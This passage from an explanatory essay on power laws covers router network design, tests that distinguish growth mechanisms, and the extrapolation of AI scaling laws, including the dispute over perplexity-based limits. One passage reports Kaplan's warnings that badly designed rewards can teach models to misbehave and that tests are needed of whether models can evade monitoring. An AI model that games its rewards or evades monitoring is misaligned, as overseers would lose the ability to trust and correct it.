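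Long cables are expensive, so merging traffic close to the users saves money. A well-designed network therefore has a core of fast routers with few links each, and its best-connected routers are at the edge, where they collect traffic from many users with slow connections. Preferential attachment produces the opposite layout, because its best-connected nodes are usually the oldest and lie near the centre.

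The team grew a network of 1,000 nodes by preferential attachment and then rearranged its links. Replacing the links A–B and C–D with A–D and C–B, for example, changes the layout but not the number of links each node has. They also generated a random network with the same distribution of links per node. For each network, they calculated the most traffic it could carry within its routers' limits. The last column of the table shows how strongly well-connected nodes link to one another, on a scale from 0 to 1.

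| Network | Maximum traffic (gigabits per second) | Links among well-connected nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for performance | 1,130 | 0.05 |
| Modelled on Abilene, a US research network | 395 | 0.03 |
| Poorly designed, with a chain as its core | 18.6 | 0.07 |
| Random | 16.4 | 0.65 |
| Preferential attachment | 11.9 | 0.46 |

The best design carried 95 times as much traffic as the network grown by preferential attachment, where the central hubs saturated while other routers had spare capacity. The measure in the last column distinguishes the designed networks from the random ones, but not the good designs from the bad one.

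The layout also matters for security. Other researchers had argued that an attacker could break up the internet by disabling a few hubs. This is plausible if the hubs are in the centre, but disabling a hub at the edge would mainly cut off its own users.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks. They also obtained the power law by rearranging an existing network, so the experiment doesn't show that good design produces power laws. They think the number of links per router mostly reflects how much users' demands vary, and that the same core can support very different distributions of links. Some evidence from real networks supports the layout. Abilene's core routers had only 5 to 12 connections each, and *Understanding Internet topology* adds evidence from a large commercial provider and an internet mapping project. Li and colleagues don't extend their results to the web,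 where physical limits matter less.

### Evidence that separates the mechanisms

The table lists what the simplest version of each main mechanism predicts besides the power law. Adding fitness or ageing can change several of these predictions.

| Evidence | Preferential attachment | Multiplicative growth | Optimisation | Mixture of exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age against size | oldest items are largest | strong relation if lifetimes vary, weak once a floor has taken effect | no relation; size depends on local risk | no relation needed |
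| Growth rate against size | same average percentage; scatter shrinks with size | same average percentage; same scatter at all sizes | no growth rule | each member has its own rate, whatever its size |
| Distribution within one age group | exponential | lognormal, or a power law once a floor has taken effect | power law, even in a system built all at once | heavy tail if rates vary within the group |
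| Individual against average curves | large items stay close to the average path | individual paths wander widely | each part follows the assumed relation between resources and loss | individuals are exponential; only the average follows a power law |
| Location of the cutoff | moves outward as the system grows | moves outward with time, up to a limit set by the longest lifetime | set by the rarest risk in the plan | set by the slowest member |
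| Response to a changed input | artificial popularity brings further gains | removing the floor leaves a lognormal that keeps widening | moving the hazards sharply raises the average loss | removing the slowest members leaves an exponential |

The scatter of growth around its average distinguishes preferential attachment from multiplicative growth. Average growth doesn't, because it is proportional to size in both. Suppose items double in size in a year on average. In Yule's process every unit multiplies independently, so the final size of an item that starts at size k has a standard deviation of √(2k). That is 14% of the starting size for an item of 100, but only 1.4% for an item of 10,000. In multiplicative growth a single random factor applies to the whole item, so the percentage is the same for both sizes.

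How fast a cutoff moves can also be evidence about the cause. In Barabási and Albert's model, quadrupling the size of the network about doubles the number of links to its best-connected node. In Roman and Bertolotti's process, quadrupling the observation time quadruples the size of the largest possible cascade.

Sometimes even a complete history cannot identify the process that produced it. Markov analysed a version of Price's urn in 1907, in which the player returns every ball drawn and adds another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one red and one black ball, the chance of drawing red, red, black is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. Now replace the urn with a biased coin whose chance of landing red is fixed but unknown, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. The chance of red, red, black is again 1/12, and every other sequence also has the same probability under both processes. Yet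 each red ball drawn from the urn makes red more likely on the next draw, while the coin's chance of landing red never changes.

An intervention distinguishes the urn from the coin. After red, red, black, the next result is red with probability 3/5 in both cases. If someone then secretly adds five red balls to the urn, its probability of red rises to 4/5, but painting extra red marks on the scoreboard does not change the coin. Experiments that show popularity to only some people are useful for the same reason.

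### A distribution and a curve from AI

Wei and colleagues found that the number of models derived from each model on Hugging Face approximately follows a power law with a = 0.92. The most practical test of the cause is to compare models created in the same month, counting each model together with its derivatives. If all the models are equally fit, preferential attachment gives an exponential distribution of these counts. With an average count of 5, about 1 model in 70,000 should then exceed 50, compared with about 1 in 90 for a lognormal distribution with the same average and a standard deviation of 1.5 in the logarithm.

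A few thousand models would be enough to distinguish these cases. A heavy tail among models released in the same month would show that age isn't the main reason for the inequality, but the tail could still come from fitness, random growth or both. To separate the effect of popularity from that of fitness, Hugging Face could promote randomly chosen new models and measure whether they keep gaining derivatives faster than other new models after the promotion ends.

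For the curve of loss against training tokens, the exponent is some evidence of the cause, because Liu and Gore's theory predicts that it is one third. In an alternative theory, the exponent could depend on the text, with any value from 0.1 to 0.6 equally likely in advance. Liu and Gore's fit to Hoffmann's runs, 0.34 ± 0.01, is 16 times as likely under their theory as under the alternative. But the earlier fit to about 200 of those runs, 0.30 ± 0.01, is 13 times as likely under the alternative. The choice of runs and fitting method therefore matters more than the stated error margins.

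To identify the cause of a power law, other kinds of evidence are more useful than a better estimate of its exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues predicted the exponent from separate measurements of the text, as well as how the curves for different context lengths should line up. A theory with an adjustable exponent could match the overall curve without passing either test. Barkeshli and colleagues removed the power law from the training sequences and found that the loss still followed a power law.

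### When the details don't matter

An opposing view treats the shared exponent as the important discovery and the differences between systems as a distraction. Physics World's *Pondering the power law* describes the argument that if earthquakes and measles outbreaks follow the same power law, their dynamics must be similar in some way. This reasoning has worked very well for phase transitions, where physicists call shared exponents universality.

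Simkin and Roychowdhury explain why with a triangular grid in which each site is filled with probability p. Group the sites in threes and treat a group as filled if at least two of its sites are. The probability that a group is filled is

p′ = p³ + 3p²(1−p)

If p is exactly 1/2, p′ is also 1/2, so the grid looks the same at every scale. If p is slightly below 1/2, each regrouping multiplies the difference between p and 1/2 by 1.5 and shrinks lengths by a factor of √3. The width of the largest clusters therefore grows as that difference to the power −ln √3/ln 1.5, or about −1.35, as p approaches 1/2. The accepted value is −4/3.

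A square grid has a different threshold, about 0.593, but the same exponent, because repeated regrouping removes the differences between the two grids.

This defence of power laws holds when a theory shows which details don't matter, when nobody can tune the exponent by changing the rest, and when the theory's other predictions also succeed. For a critical point, those predictions include several related exponents and the loss of the power law away from the threshold. The defence doesn't cover Yule's process, because changing either growth rate changes the exponent a.

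Even where universality holds, we can't identify the cause from the exponents. A magnet and a fluid can have the same exponents, so measuring them doesn't show which system we have. Universality lets us make some predictions without knowing the cause, such as how fast clusters grow near the threshold, but predicting where the threshold lies still requires the details of the grid.

Liu and Gore claim that neural networks have universal exponents. This claim is stronger than saying that a power law fits the data well, and it is easier to refute. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the parameter exponent of small networks changed with the training set-up. If large models behaved the same way, their exponents would not be universal.

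Outside physics, researchers have often assumed universality without such a theory. Sornette thinks that inferring self-organised criticality from a power law is often unwarranted, because many other mechanisms produce power laws. Muñoz notes that Zipf's law can arise in a system far from any critical point if a hidden variable, such as a common input, affects all its parts. Li and colleagues cite Mandelbrot's more extreme argument that power laws arise for purely mathematical reasons and, like normal distributions, need no special explanation.

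In 2012 Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter warned in *Science* that a power law needs both statistical support and a mechanism. According to Physics World, they thought many studies of power laws had poor statistical foundations and revealed little about the systems involved. Metabolic rate is a more promising case. It rises as a power of an animal's body mass, and Muñoz credits theories that derive this relation from the network that carries nutrients around the body. But Altmann includes this law among those whose validity researchers still question.

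## Extrapolating AI scaling trends

A power law can support a forecast even if nobody knows what process produces it, as long as that process continues. The forecaster also needs the right formula, its exponent and, for a loss curve, the floor. Small errors in these hardly affect predictions within the range of the data, but their effect grows quickly outside it.

### Two curves that agree and then diverge

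Suppose the loss of a series of models follows

L = 1.8 + (C/C₀)^(−0.178)

where C₀ is the compute of the smallest run. The loss is 2.80 at C₀ and 2.24 at 100 C₀. A power law without a floor, 2.8·(C/C₀)^(−0.0484), passes through the same two points. At a million times C₀, the first formula gives 1.89 and the second gives 1.43, well below the true floor.

A third run at 10 C₀ would help distinguish the curves, which predict 2.46 and 2.50 there. Three runs are also the minimum needed to calculate the floor and the exponent, but the result is very sensitive to error. The table shows the effect of a 0.01 (0.4%) error in the middle measurement.

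| Fit | Estimated floor | Loss at 10,000 C₀ | Loss at 1 million C₀ | Compute needed for a loss of 1.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact measurements | 1.80 | 1.99 | 1.89 | 43,000 C₀ |
| Middle one 0.01 too high | 1.66 | 1.95 | 1.81 | 11,000 C₀ |
| Middle one 0.01 too low | 1.90 | 2.03 | 1.95 | 830,000 C₀ |
| No floor | none | 1.79 | 1.43 | 1,800 C₀ |

The three fits with a floor differ by at most 0.14 in their forecasts of the loss, but by a factor of about 75 in the compute needed to reach a loss of 1.95. Data that are good enough to forecast the loss can therefore be nearly useless for forecasting how much compute a given loss requires. More runs would reduce the error, especially if they covered a wider range of compute.

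### Where the line should bend

The explanations of neural scaling laws in earlier sections give similar curves over the range measured so far, but they differ on what would change the slope.

| Explanation | What should bend the line | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold | the network's regions become narrow enough to reveal smaller kinds of variation | shallower |
| Quantisation | the frequencies of rarer skills fall at a different rate | steeper or shallower |
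| Entropy and correlations | the useful context reaches the longest context the model can read | levels off |
| Overlapping features | the network's width reaches the size of the vocabulary | steeper |
| Averaging over layers | layers stop making the same update | steeper if they follow a smooth path instead |
| Peaked predictions | the model's scores approach the scale that matches the true probabilities | steeper, then flat at the floor |

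Under theories based on the data, the trend should also bend when developers run out of new text. Increasing model size can then remove only the parameter term, which is about half of a compute-optimal model's reducible loss in Besiroglu and colleagues' fit. In the example above, if text ran out at 100 C₀, the loss at a million C₀ would be 2.02 instead of 1.89.

Rare skills make this limit worse. If a model needs 100 examples to learn a skill that comes up once in a trillion tokens, it needs 100 trillion tokens of text.

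This calculation assumes that training on repeated text does not lower the loss. In Liu and Gore's account, the loss should keep falling until the model starts to memorise the repeated text, so the bend would come later.

The bend expected when width reaches vocabulary size is probably far off. With Kaplan's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the best ratio of width to depth for Hoffmann's runs, that would happen at about 24 trillion parameters. Training such a model compute-optimally would take about 5 × 10^28 operations, roughly 80,000 times as many as Chinchilla took. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. Parameters grow as the cube of the width, so a vocabulary four times as large would put the bend at 64 times as many parameters. The bend could also be weak, because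 a network represents many concepts besides tokens.

The limit set by context length is even further away, if the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues holds at that scale. Given the correlations they measured in TinyStories, extending the useful context from 30 to 100,000 tokens would take about 1.6 million times as much text.

### Breaks that earlier data cannot show

Some curves have already changed slope within the measured range. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws smoothly:

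y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ)

Here y is the measure of performance, x is the resource and a is the limit that y approaches. The first stretch has slope c₀. Break i happens around x = dᵢ and adds cᵢ to the slope. A smaller fᵢ makes the break sharper. The symbol ∏ means the product of the factors for all the breaks. Without any breaks, the equation is the power law with a floor.

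The sharpness of a break determines how much warning there is. Suppose a break adds 0.2 to the slope and f is 0.1. At half the resource level where the break happens, the part of the loss above the limit is 0.002% lower than it would be without the break, which no experiment could detect. At ten times the break's resource level, it is 37% lower. With f = 1, the break is gradual, and the difference is already 8% at half the break's resource level.

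Caballero and colleagues demonstrated this with a transformer that learned to add four-digit numbers. Its error began to fall much faster at around 415 training examples, but they could extrapolate the curve accurately only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. They then simulated the same curve without noise, as if they had averaged over infinitely many runs, and the fit still needed points from 415 examples or more. They conclude that no current method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies well beyond the data.

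Allowing for breaks still improved many forecasts. Caballero and colleagues compared their formula with four others on a benchmark of scaling data, and theirs extrapolated best on 50 of 72 image tasks and 15 of 20 language tasks. Their formula has more adjustable constants, but these alone can't explain the advantage, because the comparison used points left out of the fit.

The broken power law's advantage was smallest for the loss of language models. In the benchmark's five such series, the ordinary power law with a floor had a typical error of 0.03% to 0.17%, and the broken version did better in four. Without a floor, the ordinary power law's error was 10 to 22 times as large, so including the floor mattered more than allowing for a break.

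### The record of loss forecasts

The best-known success is OpenAI's accurate forecast of GPT-4's final loss on a body of internal code. According to its 2023 technical report, OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, using a power law plus a constant fitted to smaller models. Those models used the same methods and at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI also forecast the model's success rate on a set of programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

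This is good evidence that loss can be predicted over a factor of 10,000 when the methods stay the same. But OpenAI published the forecast after it had succeeded, and companies have little reason to publish forecasts that fail.

Later disclosures include more results but few forecasts. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, but not what the company had predicted for each one. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the losses of Anthropic's models and wrote that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. That matches the GPT-4 result, but outsiders can't check how often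 such forecasts are right without a list of forecasts made before training.

### From loss to abilities

People care more about what a model can do than about its loss, but abilities are harder to forecast than loss. One reason is that a test may require many correct tokens in a row. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.5, it gets a ten-token answer right about 0.1% of the time. With a per-token probability of 0.9, it gets the answer right about 35% of the time, and with 0.99, about 90%. Steady improvement in per-token accuracy can therefore look like a sudden jump in test scores.

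A skill can also have little effect on the average loss. If it matters for one token in 10,000 and reduces the loss on those tokens by 2 nats, it lowers the average by only 0.0002 nats. Two models with almost the same loss could differ in many such skills.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related models' error rates to their loss. Performance improved smoothly and predictably with scale on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the others, it got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or showed no trend.

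The text used to measure loss also mattered. Lourie and colleagues used a conversational question-answering test to compare models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. Among models with the same loss on C4, those trained on RedPajama scored higher, but when loss was measured on computer code instead, those trained on C4 scored higher.

Even on the same task, results could differ between two studies. Accuracy on a test of common-sense questions rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which used a different number of answer choices. Accuracy on a test of yes-or-no questions showed no trend in the second study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

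Some of the missing trends might appear at larger scales, because one of the two studies used models of at most a billion parameters, and small models often do little better than guessing. Lourie and colleagues also expect that better methods may overcome some of the difficulties. The results therefore don't show that 61% of abilities are inherently unpredictable, but they do show that a forecaster has to establish a trend for each task and set-up instead of assuming one.

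### Perplexity as a yardstick

The weak link between loss and ability is central to a recent policy dispute. Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and not exceed a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a limit on perplexity is also a limit on loss.

On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve important open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the probability would be about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be. He also says that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear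 at which log-perplexity.

Kaplan mainly objects that reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards good results, can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. The table gives the figures that IT之家 reports from his reply. The last column is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
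|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Three successive Claude Sonnet models also had nearly equal losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 140. Kaplan adds that companies could game the measure, and that limiting only pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to misbehave.

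OpenAI had already acknowledged some of this. Pachocki listed advances outside pretraining as a weakness of the measure, and the company's later statement, *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Kaplan also wants a combination of checks, including capability tests after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and external auditors working inside companies. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much weight to give pretraining loss.

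Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because loss per token depends on how the text is split into tokens. A model with a loss of 0.225 nats per byte has a loss of 0.90 nats per token if its tokens average 4 bytes, and 0.945 if they average 4.2 bytes. Loss also depends on the test text, so Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Microsoft avoided both problems by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text with the same tokens. The model scored 0.819, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

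Because the floor is unknown, it is difficult to tell how much more compute one limit takes to reach than another. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.3, going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 15% of the reducible loss. If it is 0.6, the same step removes 44%. With a compute exponent of 0.178, taken from Hoffmann's runs on other text, the step would take 2.5 times the compute with a floor of 0.3 and 25 times with a floor of 0.6. Equally spaced limits could therefore become much harder to reach as models approach the floor.

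### Fixed methods and progress over time

A trend over time combines the effect of more compute with changes in methods and data. Any of these can speed up or slow down, so the trend can change even if the scaling law for fixed methods still holds.

Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's losses barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Extending that trend would have given a loss of about 0.9 in 2026, well above the 0.76 OpenAI reached. Pachocki attributes the sudden improvement mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured the loss may explain the curve's shape, and others have asked whether the figures account for a change of tokens after GPT-4. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact but doesn't rule it out.

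Model abilities kept improving while the loss stayed nearly flat, and their rate of improvement also changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Extrapolating the previous two years' trend in early 2024 would have predicted only about half of the gain over the next two years.

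Forecasters often express better algorithms as extra compute. Ord's *The Scaling Paradox*, discussed below, quotes estimates from Epoch AI that training compute grew about fourfold a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Together these act like a twelvefold annual increase in compute, which cuts the reducible loss by 36% a year if the exponent is 0.178. If training compute stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the annual cut would be 18%.

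That second figure assumes that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute. But many improvements are scale-dependent, meaning they help little in small training runs and more in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, might save 10% of the compute in small runs but make a run with 10^25 operations four times as efficient.

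When a new method's benefit depends on scale, small experiments can make it look worse than it will be at full size. Measurements from years when compute was growing can also exaggerate how fast algorithms would improve if compute stopped growing, because some of the measured gain came from using the same ideas in larger runs.

The second effect matters for the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without more computing hardware. Many models of this process depend on a ratio r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

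Davidson argues that the exaggeration is probably small because companies likely measure progress over short periods. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, the apparent gain is 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company would have to train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold.

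Even in this example, the annual growth rate of efficiency falls by 24% on a logarithmic scale. That would reduce an r of 2 to about 1.5, which doesn't change the conclusion, but it would reduce an r of 1.2 to 0.91, which reverses it. Davidson's numbers are illustrative, and he asks companies to publish the real ones.

### Are the returns diminishing?

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Ord argued that the scaling laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". With Kaplan's compute exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used roughly 70 times the compute of the model before it. Researchers in most other fields would think an approach was failing if each visible improvement needed such a large increase in resources.

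Part of that millionfold increase in compute comes from the choice of measure. Kaplan's formula has no floor, so it describes the total loss. Halving only the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute, using the refitted exponent of 0.178. As shown earlier, a constant floor is also enough to flatten the curve of total loss on logarithmic axes. The flattening of Hoffmann's curve therefore need not mean that it scales even worse than a power law, as Ord concludes. Returns still diminish steeply on either measure.

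Ord accepts that the practical value of AI may grow much faster than its technical scores. For value to keep up with compute, each halving of the reducible loss would have to make a model about 49 times as valuable. Such an increase is not absurd for a technology that might replace a large share of human labour, but the scaling law can't show whether it happens.

One argument for increasing value is that small gains in reliability make much longer tasks possible. If each step of a task fails 1% of the time, an agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps. If the failure rate is 0.1%, it has an even chance of completing 693. But if the failure rate fell in proportion to the reducible loss, task length would still follow a power law, and a thousandfold increase in compute would make the tasks only 3.4 times as long. In METR's long-run trend, the length of tasks that leading agents can complete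 grows by about that factor every year, and Epoch AI reports that the growth sped up by 40% in October 2024. Other improvements must therefore have contributed, or failures must fall faster than the loss.

Pachocki makes a different argument, that smaller reductions in loss will bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor. The mathematical results at 0.76 are consistent with this. Mowshowitz objects that everything about these models was improving at the same time, so the correlation doesn't show that the lower loss caused the results.

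Ord also thinks that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result without improving how quickly performance rises with compute. Algorithms whose advantage grows with scale are an exception, but their effect on the exponent may be modest. If the compute saving grew from 1.1-fold at 10^20 operations to 4-fold at 10^25, as in Davidson's illustration, an exponent of 0.178 would rise to about 0.20.

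Most forecasters have underestimated recent AI progress, even though returns to compute diminish. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, and only company leaders were too optimistic, by a small margin. Todd himself predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

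Todd's results are consistent with Ord's argument, which is about progress per unit of compute. Progress over time can be fast despite poor returns to compute if spending grows quickly and methods improve. The results also don't justify raising every estimate, because the forecasts cover one period of rapid growth, and forecasters who rely on the same information tend to make the same mistakes.

### How to report an extrapolation

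A forecaster can guard against many of these errors by fitting several formulas to the smaller runs, testing them on the largest runs available, and discarding any formula that misses by more than the measurement error. The forecast is then the range given by the remaining formulas, rather than the result of the best fit. The forecaster should also state which process is assumed to continue and what would stop it.

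In the example at the start of this section, the formula without a floor is off by 0.04 for the run at 10 C₀, so a measurement accurate to 0.01 rules it out. The forecast for a million C₀ might then read: "between 1.81 and 1.95 if methods stay the same and new text remains available; about 2.02 if text runs out at 100 C₀ and repeating it doesn't help". It should also include a warning that a sharp break beyond 100 C₀ could make all of these figures wrong.

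Forecasting an ability requires further estimates of how it depends on loss and how much later training will improve it, each with its own range of error. A forecast for a particular date also requires estimates of how fast spending will grow and algorithms will improve.

The cheapest way to narrow the range of forecasts is often to do one more run of intermediate size. In the example, the remaining forecasts at 1,000 C₀ range from 2.07 to 2.11, so a measurement accurate to 0.01 would rule out some of them before anyone pays for the largest run.
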